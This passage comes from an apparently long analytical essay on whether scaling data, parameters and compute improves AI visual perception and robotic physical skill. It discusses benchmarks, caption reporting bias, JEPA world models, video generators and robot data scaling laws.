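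Some of the "larger" models also use fewer parameters for each token than smaller models do. Qwen3-VL's 30-billion-parameter model, which lost at jigsaws and fell behind the 8-billion one in KidVis, has a mixture-of-experts design that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, while the 8-billion model uses all of its parameters. This doesn't explain every case, because 193 remained when the team excluded all mixture-of-experts models.

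Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the 375 cases but left 96. On BLINK, 42% remained. Some of the disappearances were less encouraging than they look, because reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy in 251 of the 375 cases. In Visual Room 2.0, versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length scored an average of 1.6 points lower on perception than the ordinary versions. If the visual tokens lack the necessary detail, more reasoning can't recover it.

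### Larger language models with the same eyes

In most of these comparisons, a "larger" model is one with a larger language model. Zhao and colleagues count only the language model's parameters in N, although the encoder may also change between sizes. The encoder can be a very small part of the whole model. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open model, the vision encoder has 401 million of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one in 7,000, according to the model card. If the encoder's features don't show which way a line goes at a crossing, enlarging the rest of the model is expensive and only helps it guess better.

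Developers can scale the visual side by training a better encoder, as Meta did with DINOv3, or by giving the language model more visual tokens. QwenVL's errors fell steadily as the number of visual tokens rose. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a developer with extra compute for answering questions should increase QwenVL's visual tokens faster than its parameters, but InternVL's parameters faster than its visual tokens. For 70% of the questions, however, enlarging the pictures from 224 to 2,048 pixels didn't change the number of tiles InternVL divided them into, so its visual tokens varied too little to show much of their benefit.

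A study that increases only the language model's parameters can't show that scaling compute and data in general fails to improve perception. The image encoder also needs training data, often captioned pictures.

### What captions leave out

People rarely write captions that describe everything in a picture. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention the 37 people standing behind the field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. They draw on a linguistic theory that speakers try to be brief and relevant, and so leave out what a listener can see or doesn't need. "A cat and a dog" is usually enough, and "a cat to the left of a dog" would make a listener wonder why the position mattered.

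The team searched the two billion captions in LAION, a public collection of web pictures, for words about position, number, negation and time. They checked samples by hand to estimate how often the words described something visible. They also tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, by asking it to choose the right caption for a picture. The table shows the range of scores for models of five sizes. People scored 100% on every test.

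| Skill | Share of captions | OpenCLIP accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (on, under, left, right) | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Counting from 2 to 10 | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Negation ("not red") | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Time (before or after an event) | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

Kamath and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-caption pairs from LAION. More compute did not improve the results for position or time. It helped very slightly with negation, but the models mostly ignored the word "not" and so did worse than guessing. Counting improved, and it was also the most common of the four skills in the captions. But the counting test may overstate OpenCLIP's ability, because the test's pictures also originally came from LAION.

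Rarity can't fully explain the failure on position, since 0.1% of two billion captions is still 2 million examples. CLIP's training is probably part of the reason. Few of the other captions in a batch will mention both a cat and a dog, so the model can find the right one without learning what "left of" means. Adding millions of similar pairs creates little extra training pressure to learn it.

Captions from other languages didn't help either. A version of OpenCLIP also trained on translated captions scored 27.4% on position and 23.3% on counting, compared with 30.6% and 43.4% for the ordinary version of the same size. Speakers of different languages seem to leave many of the same things out of their captions, even though they may notice different things in a picture.

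Asking captioners for the missing information works better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions for a well-known dataset, only 2% of the captions included a negation and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these details, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. The share of captions that described position rose from 8% to 14%, and the share that included counts rose from 23% to 39%.

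To test whether such data would improve a model, the team further trained LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model, on about 26,000 examples. When about 7% of the examples involved counting, as in ordinary data, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 50.7%. When 39% involved counting, the score rose to 54.4%. The gain is small compared with the gap between the model and people, but because both runs used the same amount of data, the comparison isolates the effect of its content.

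Models can also learn these skills from data other than captions. Molmo, another open model, had fewer useful descriptions of position in its training text than LLaVA-1.5 (2.2% versus 4.7%). Yet the better of its two 7-billion-parameter versions scored 87.6% on position, compared with 37.6% for LLaVA-1.5 at the same size. Molmo's developers also trained it on the coordinates of objects in pictures, which give the positions that captions leave out.

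The paper's title is therefore too broad. Its scaling experiment shows that more captions of the usual kind won't teach a CLIP model about position or time. But some leading companies' models from 2024 did well on these tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scoring 98.5% on position and OpenAI's o1 scoring 97% on time. The best score on negation in the study was only 64.7%, also from o1. The companies did not publish their training data, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the improvement came from data that filled the gaps.

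### Tools and training at the frontier

Since then, the leading models have improved very quickly at some hard perceptual tasks. *BabyVision* is a test of 388 questions that need little language, such as tracing lines and spotting small differences. When the test came out, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model scored above 20.5% on counting blocks in three-dimensional stacks, where people scored 100%. On one line-tracing task, Gemini scored 83.3%, but most other models scored zero.

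By July 2026, the best models, with help from software, were close to the adult average. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares five models on three tests. ZeroBench is a set of deliberately difficult questions about pictures. A model passes a question if any of its five attempts is right. PerceptionBench is Moonshot AI's own test of basic visual skills.

| Model | BabyVision with Python | ZeroBench | ZeroBench with Python | PerceptionBench |
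|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 23% | 46% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 17% | 35% | 59.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 23% | 41% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 22% | 41% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 17% | 34% | 47.2% |

Being able to run Python code roughly doubled every model's ZeroBench score. A model that can run code can crop and enlarge part of a picture, which recovers detail lost in resizing. It can also write a program that follows a line pixel by pixel, so ordinary software does some of the perceptual work. That is good enough for someone who only wants the right answer, but it would help less in a robot that has to catch a falling glass and has no time to write a program.

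The best model scored only about 60% on PerceptionBench, which suggests that basic perceptual skills remain weak. Moonshot AI gives no human score, so the size of the gap between models and people is unknown.

New training also made a large difference, without any increase in parameters. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% on BabyVision without running code, while Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size released in August 2026, scored 65.7%. Running code raised the newer model's score to 85.6%, almost the same as Kimi K3's, though Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many parameters. The two companies may have set up their tests differently, and Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion parameters per token, but size clearly wasn't the most important factor.

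Other results also suggest that perception doesn't simply follow from size or general ability. In a June 2026 ranking by LLM Stats, Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.6% on BabyVision and a 122-billion-parameter model from the same generation scored 40.2%. The larger model is another mixture of experts, with about 10 billion active parameters. Alibaba Cloud lists a BabyVision score of 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Its successor, Opus 4.6, beat Qwen3.8-27B on one programming test, 78.2% to 73.0%, but scored 12.6% on BabyVision without running code.

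Some of Qwen's improvement may be specific to puzzles like BabyVision's. Between the same two generations, its score rose from 84.1% to 85.9% on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, and from 62.5% to 65.5% on ERQA, which tests the visual reasoning that robots need. Its RealWorldQA score was already high, but it had plenty of room to improve on ERQA. A gain of 37 points on BabyVision and 3 on ERQA looks more like the result of training for particular skills than of a general improvement in vision.

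GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether larger models get better at hard perceptual tasks, because the games use simple grids of coloured squares and the difficulty is mostly in working out the rules.

Qwen's model stayed the same size, so extra parameters can't explain its gains, but extra compute or data, which also count as scaling, could. Alibaba has not said how much of either it used. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the company has also kept secret the training data and methods for the largest model of that generation, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to Alibaba (2026). Separating these causes would require training one design at several sizes while independently varying the amount and kind of visual data. Saxena and colleagues call for part of this, a set of models that differ only in size and share a fully published training method.

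## Learning from video without labels

DINOv3 learns from still pictures, which show where things are but not how they move. LeCun wants machines to learn about motion and its consequences from video, using the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) he proposed in 2022. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network produces for its input. A JEPA hides part of the input and predicts the embedding of the hidden part rather than its pixels. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, Meta's world model from June 2025.

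### Predicting the hidden part

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which repeats five steps:

1. A program cuts a clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. A 16-frame clip of 256 by 256 pixels gives 2,048 blocks.
2. The program hides some of the blocks, and the encoder processes the rest.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those encodings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts an encoding for each hidden block.
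4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip.
5. The program compares the two sets of encodings for the hidden blocks, then adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring them closer.

The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip and m gives the positions of the hidden blocks. E is the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the target encoder. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, so a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) for a target of (0.5, 0.7) has a loss of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

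The encoder determines what goes into an encoding, so it can leave out unpredictable detail, as LeCun wants. But it could also leave out everything and give every clip the same encoding, which would make the loss zero. Researchers call this collapse, and DINO's training also has to prevent it. A model that has to reconstruct pixels can't get a zero loss this way, because the pixels are fixed in advance.

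V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making its target encoder slowly follow the encoder, as DINO's teacher follows its student, instead of adjusting it directly. This works in practice but has no mathematical guarantee. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) replaces this method with a rule called SIGReg, which requires the encodings in each batch to form a round, bell-shaped cloud. SIGReg projects the cloud onto many random directions and checks that each projection looks like a bell curve. Collapsed encodings would all land on one point and incur a large penalty. LeVJEPA therefore needs no target encoder or predictor, and it pulls the encodings of small crops towards the encoding of the full clip.

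### Planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 does not learn from internet video what a given robot movement would do, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes an action, the arm's position and the encoding of the current camera image, and predicts the encoding of the image a quarter of a second later. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens or closes. The team called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

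A user sets a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program then searches for an action:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. It draws 800 random actions, and the predictor works out what encoding each would lead to.
3. It scores each action by the distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's.
4. It draws 800 new actions similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds in all.
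5. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

The team tested the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and had trained on over a million robot recordings. Each figure is the average of ten attempts in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
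|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and moving a box than at grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. Each task was attempted only 20 times, so luck could explain some of the difference. The model also received two extra photographs for the longer task, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. A person had therefore already broken the task into stages, which is a large part of planning.

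Assran and colleagues report other weaknesses. The model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, so they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Its errors also accumulate, as a language model's do, so its predictions get worse the further ahead they extend.

The successor, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 points, according to Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues in *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026). It learns from the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, which helps it keep track of where things are. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) combined the two approaches to robotics by adding V-JEPA 2's encodings to a model that imitates demonstrations, which raised the model's success rate by about 7% on two sets of simulated tasks. On a real task, picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate, the combined model beat the original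 with a fifth of the demonstrations.

### What the May 2026 proof covers

Searching by distance makes sense only if distances between encodings reflect distances in the world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that they can do so under certain conditions. LeJEPA is the SIGReg method that LeVJEPA later applied to video.

Suppose N numbers describe the true state of a scene, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A camera turns them into pixels in some complicated way, and the encoder turns the pixels into an encoding. Training makes the encodings of each pair of nearby moments as similar as possible, while SIGReg keeps the encodings spread out. Klindt and colleagues assume the true numbers are independent, each follows a bell curve, and each has a correlation of ρ between the two moments. Under these assumptions, the loss can't fall below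 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that minimum only if the encoding is a rotated or mirrored copy of the true state.

The proof works by splitting each number in the encoding into a part that depends on the true state in a straight line, a part that depends on its square, and so on. If those parts make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of the total variation, then:

correlation between the two encodings = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

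With ρ = 0.9, a straight-line part keeps a correlation of 0.9, a squared part 0.81 and a cubed part 0.73. Any curved distortion makes the two encodings less alike, so training removes it. Rotating an encoding doesn't change the distances in it, so a planner that uses distances will choose the same actions as one that knows the true state, provided it has also learned what each action does.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, in the class of worlds they considered, the guarantee holds only for bell curves. They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. A straight-line formula based on the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the encodings when the arm's positions followed a bell curve, but never more than 50% when the positions came from an agent that had learned to reach targets. They suggest training on movement that resembles random exploration. Internet video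 mostly shows people doing things on purpose, so the proof offers little reassurance about the data that V-JEPA 2 used. V-JEPA 2 also prevents collapse by a different method, which the proof doesn't cover.

Later work has clarified the conditions. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) points out that the positions of a two-joint arm form a ring-shaped surface, since a joint that makes a full turn ends where it started. Forcing the encodings into a bell-shaped cloud distorts the arm's path, while giving them the right shape preserves it. This requires the developer to know the right shape, which is possible for a robot arm, but nobody knows it for a kitchen. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) adds that the proof assumes an encoding with exactly as many numbers as the true state. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns from pixels and actions, uses 192 numbers, far more than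 its simple test worlds need. Klindt and colleagues saw no obvious harm from extra numbers in their experiments, but they have no proof for that case.

### Small changes that break the models

In the same month, a group that also included LeCun and Balestriero published tests of how well such models cope with change. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, used Push-T, a simulated task in which the program pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time under conditions like those in its training. The team then altered the scene in a different version of the test, where the success rates were lower to begin with:

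| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Pusher's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Pusher's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

PLDM is an earlier model of the same kind. Both models failed almost every time when the background had a new colour, even though the colour has no effect on how a block slides. LeCun argues for predicting encodings on the grounds that they leave out irrelevant detail, but these encodings did not leave out the background colour.

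Both models were trained on only one narrow set of scenes, so they had little chance to learn that colour doesn't matter. DINO-WM uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which was already trained on a large, varied set of images. Its score fell by only two points when the pusher's colour changed, though it started much lower. This suggests that broad visual training helps with changes of colour, but the model still did badly when the pusher's size changed.

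The tests also showed that a model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plans would work. *world2vec* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a simulated arm, where one version of LeWorldModel predicted new recordings very badly but still reached its goal in 81.6% of the standard planning tests. One possible reason is that developers write the distance rule by hand after training. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) argues that such a rule treats all parts of the encoding alike, although only some of them matter for the task. The encoding may also lack information the planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that do not collapse but still omit physical facts about the scene. Training the encoder to capture those facts improved planning, especially with little data, but someone must supply the facts,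 which removes part of the appeal of learning without labels.

### Models that generate the video

Other companies build world models that do produce pixels. Google's Project Genie, which runs on its Genie 3 model, turns a prompt into a realistic scene that a user can move around in, generating new frames in response to the user's actions. According to 雷峰网, the bet behind such models is that a generator will learn the laws of physics if it has to produce a convincing enough next frame.

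Generating video takes a lot of computing power. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, reports that each user of the start-up Odyssey's second model needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000. But unlike a JEPA alone, a generator lets people watch the output and see what is wrong with it, and lets another AI system practise inside the generated world. A JEPA's prediction is a list of numbers, which is useful for choosing an action but doesn't show people what will happen.

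Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, as planners. They adapted Cosmos to the same robot data and ran both models on the same type of graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, so it evaluated about 150 times as many actions per second. Planning all 18 actions allowed in the pick-and-place task would take just under five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts. Both models grasped a box in 20% of attempts, but Cosmos never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task.

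### Tests of physical understanding

A generator can produce a convincing video without having learned the physics behind it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a user asks for a falling apple, the apple may fall only because the prompt mentioned it. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical rules it follows: objects should not start moving without a force, change shape for no reason, pass through each other or float, and liquids should flow naturally. The Physics-IQ test, from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), gives a generator the start of a filmed event and compares its continuation with what really happened. The generators available at the time did badly, and those with the most realistic pictures did not score best on physics.

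These tests can't show whether more scale would help, because nobody outside the companies knows what the generators trained on. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and co-authors avoided that problem by training video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws, so they knew what every model had trained on and could measure its errors. The models predicted motion almost perfectly within the range of the training data, and their predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved with scale. But larger models and more data did not fix their errors at speeds and sizes outside the training range. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, then speed and finally shape.

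This is good evidence that a low error on familiar cases doesn't mean a model has found the underlying law. Maes and colleagues cite a similar 2026 analysis, in which powerful sequence models fitted trajectories accurately without recovering the laws that produced them. When a developer can't teach a model the law, widening the range of its data can sometimes help instead, and the improvement on new combinations suggests that it would for many everyday scenes. Kang's team did not test a JEPA, so their result doesn't show that predicting encodings would have done better. The Push-T results suggest that small JEPAs also have trouble outside their training range.

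*IntPhys 2* (2025), a test from Meta, lets researchers compare the two kinds of model. It uses computer-made videos of possible and impossible events to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Psychologists test babies similarly by checking whether an impossible event surprises them. Most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

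Pascale Fung, a co-founder of LeCun's company AMI Labs, returned to this test in a July 2026 lecture, which Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reproduces in Chinese. She said that the best generative model had scored 55.6% and that JEPA models had done better, but still worse than people. LeCun himself says that babies need only a few months, and far less to watch, to learn that hidden objects still exist. JEPA models' weaker results on this test count against the idea that predicting encodings of enough video will by itself produce a child's grasp of physics.

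### Encodings and pixels at equal cost

The comparison with Cosmos is not a fair test of which kind of training is better. Cosmos had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video, compared with about 1 billion parameters and a million hours for V-JEPA 2. It is impressive that V-JEPA 2 did better with less, but Meta's team had adapted its rival's model itself and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. Much of V-JEPA 2's advantage may also come from planning that takes less computation.

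Models that fill in missing pixels are more similar to JEPAs. One of them, VideoMAEv2, has about as many parameters as V-JEPA 2 but scored 56.1% at recognizing actions that depend on motion, compared with 75.3% for V-JEPA 2. On ImageNet the scores were 71.4% and 84.6%. However, the two models trained on different data, and the researchers who tested them may have used different classifiers. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), describes a study that found that training a model to predict rather than reconstruct makes its encodings useful for choosing actions. That favours JEPAs over models like VideoMAEv2, but not necessarily over generators that produce future frames, because those also predict.

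*LeVJEPA* compares video-learning methods while controlling for both data and compute. Its method matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less compute when both were trained on the same videos for the same number of passes. Most of the saving comes from discarding 95% of the patches in each clip, which also improved the results. With equal compute, the method beat the strongest rival video method by 7.6 points on ImageNet but was only competitive on motion. These were small experiments on a fifth of a standard collection of short clips, so the advantage could shrink or grow at larger scale.

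Predicting pixels may still have a place in JEPA training, even though LeCun considers it pointless. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) replaces V-JEPA's slowly changing target encoder with a frozen one. The researchers first train the target encoder to reconstruct missing pixels, then freeze it and train a second encoder to predict its encodings. Because the targets are fixed, collapse is no longer a danger. For the same total compute, including the first stage, this method was more accurate than V-JEPA's, and a small target encoder that needed little compute was good enough.

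Predicting encodings therefore seems to take less compute, both for learning to recognize what happens in a video and for choosing a robot's next movement. None of these studies trains a large JEPA and a large video generator on the same videos with the same compute and then tests both on the same robot, so it is unclear whether JEPAs also learn more physics from the same data.

### What larger JEPAs gain

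Assran and colleagues improved V-JEPA 2 mostly by scaling it up. They measured the average accuracy on six recognition tasks after each change:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| From 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 |
| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| From 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 |
| Longer clips at higher resolution | 0.7 |

Together, these changes raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2%, removing about a quarter of the errors. In a separate comparison, selecting the videos carefully added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in the number of videos did.

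Size helped more with prediction. V-JEPA 2 was shown a video of someone cooking and given five guesses at the action that would start one second later. The version with 300 million parameters included the right action 32.7% of the time, and the version with 1 billion did so 38.0% of the time. PlausiVL, a system built on a language model with up to 7 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's lead over this much larger system came from its method, and increasing its size widened the lead.

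LeCun's alternative is therefore a different approach that still needs scale, though it may need less compute to get started. Kuhn and colleagues trained a very small LeVJEPA for 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, using unlabelled videos of people walking through cities, and it learned to recognize some of the objects in ImageNet. Maes and colleagues think researchers may need both better designs and "systematic scaling" to build models that still work when the background changes colour.

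## Whether more data gives robots and cars physical skill

LeCun's contrast between theorems and housework is old. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. In the 2020 blog post *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, a roboticist writes that anyone who has tried to build a robot will see that it is no paradox.

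### A law or an observation

Moravec attributed the contrast to evolution. In his account, seeing and walking feel easy only because people are so good at them, with a billion years of experience built into the brain's sensory and motor regions. He thought abstract thought, by comparison, may be less than 100,000 years old.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes that the paradox is a law and points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If there were 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy and hard, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers left out the two groups they rarely discuss, every remaining task would be easy for one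 and hard for the other.

The paradox also has a poor record as a forecast. People cited computer vision as an example until deep learning transformed object recognition in about 2012. The essay suggests that machines reason well where the rules are fixed and answers are quick to check, which is close to Marcus's explanation for the Riemann proof.

Robotics is still hard, but the reason may simply be a lack of data. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and notes that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Companies can test this explanation by collecting robot data, and several have now done so on a large scale.

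### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of these companies train vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. The start-up Physical Intelligence introduced one called π0 in October 2024. TWIML AI's *π0*, a podcast episode with the company's co-founder Sergey Levine, describes its two main parts, a vision-language model and an "action expert" that produces the movements. A developer typically builds a VLA in four steps:

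1. Start with a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text.
2. Attach the action expert, a second network that takes the first one's output and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. Train the combination on recordings of many tasks. In teleoperation, a common way to make them, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands.
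4. Train it further on demonstrations of the particular job the robot will do.

In the last two steps, the model learns to predict what the demonstrator did next. It can't simply learn the average, for the same reason that a model trained on squared error predicts two half-visible balls. If half the demonstrators reach around a jug on the left and half on the right, the average movement hits the jug. Many action experts therefore work like image generators, turning random numbers into one definite movement. In flow matching, the method Nvidia uses, training mixes a demonstrated action with noise:

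mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × demonstrated action

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network receives the mixture and learns to output the direction from the noise to the action. If the noise for one joint is 0.2 and the demonstrated value is 0.8, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.5 and the correct direction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. To move the robot, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Depending on the starting noise, the robot can pass to the left or the right of the jug, but it seldom runs into the jug.

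The first step gives the robot much of what earlier scaling produced. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much this can help, using a simpler system that had an image encoder but no language model. On a water-pouring task, a robot whose encoder started from the large version of Meta's DINOv2 scored 0.90 out of 1, while the same design trained from scratch scored 0.03. The small and medium versions of DINOv2 scored 0.66 and 0.81. Enlarging the network that produces the robot's movements did not help. The encoder also had to keep learning during robot training, since the robot scored zero when the researchers froze the encoder.

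Embodied learning is therefore much less of an alternative to scaling than the doubters suggest. Even a company that trains its own model from scratch can borrow the method of training a large network on varied data and then adapting it.

### More places or more practice

The same 2024 study examined how robots improve with data. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which a person moves while a camera records the view, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They divided each task into stages and scored the robot on each one.

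The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. More demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. In a test with 16 environments and over 6,400 demonstrations, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. Robots trained in 32 environments, with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, were tested on four tasks in eight new environments with new objects. They succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts. Four people collected the training data for two of those tasks in an afternoon.

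The fitted curve predicts that a near-perfect score of 0.99 for placing a computer mouse on its pad would take 1,191 environments, about 37 times as many as gave a score of 0.93. The researchers didn't test this prediction. Because they had only six data points, they fitted the curve without an error floor, so they can't rule one out. Each robot learned a single task, so a new task required collecting more data.

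### Learning from people's hands

Teleoperation is expensive because each recording needs a robot and a person to control it. Video of people working with their own hands is much cheaper. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA at Nvidia on 20,854 hours of this video, mostly from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, factories and schools. Software located 21 points on the hand in each frame and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints, so the video supplied actions as well as pictures.

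The team trained versions on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and measured how well each one predicted hand movements in new video:

error = a − b × log(hours)

The line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be exact. The error fell by the same amount each time the hours doubled. Repeating the fall between 1,000 and 20,000 hours would therefore take another twentyfold increase, to 400,000 hours. Five points over a twentyfold range can't show where this trend will start to change.

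Prediction error is a useful measure only if it tracks how well a robot performs. Zheng and colleagues tested this on tasks such as separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. After training on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task, the model with 1,000 hours of human video completed an average of 30% of each task, and the average rose with every increase in hours.

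*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a particularly well-controlled version of this experiment, which varied only the amount of human video, from none to 7,831 hours, and kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the final demonstrations the same. The success rate on four real tasks rose with each of the four increases in video. With 80 attempts per version, any one success rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, but if the amount of video made no difference, the five rates would rise in order only once in 120 times.

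Other teams have found similar trends. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same straight-line pattern for 2,000 to 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which reviews this work, says that one project has reached a million hours and that another found human data can beat an equal number of hours of robot data. Its own experiments show that variety helps independently of the number of hours. Each team tested its own models, but several teams are unlikely to have found the same pattern by mistake.

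### Half a million hours

The start-up Generalist has collected far more, using devices that people wear or hold as they work. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, with 10,000 more arriving each week. The company fitted this power law to the error after training for a particular job:

error = (D₀ ÷ D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and D₀ and α are constants for each job. As in the 2024 study, the formula has no floor. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Generalist relates this to Moravec's paradox, because language models stop improving in this way only at much smaller sizes. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised success rates.

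By April 2026 the dataset had passed half a million hours, and Generalist reported these success rates for its next model, GEN-1:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result took only about an hour of robot data. The first column shows how little a robot learns from the final demonstrations alone. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also changed its algorithms and added reinforcement learning. The company chose the tasks and says that others it tried fell short of 99%. It also reports an impressive run of 200 boxes without a failure. However, a robot that fails on 1.5% of boxes would still complete such a run about 5% of the time.

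Generalist's August 2026 model needs less teaching. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that it succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten new tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded in 83%. In another test, a robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush also swept it in with a banana and lifted it in with a dustpan. The company did not design the model to learn from single examples, and compares the result to what happened with GPT-3. Sutskever's complaint that models need far too many examples is weaker here than it was for image recognition, although the tasks are short and simple and the skills are more brittle than those from longer training.

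Xiaomi (2026) tested its robots in new places with new objects. It pretrained a model first on 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, which a vision-language model had labelled, and then on data that included over 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. The success rate in new places rose with both pretraining data and model size, with no sign of levelling off. On four new tasks, with under ten hours of demonstrations each on average, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. With up to four times the demonstrations, Xiaomi's model succeeded 85% of the time, though its success rate at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60%.

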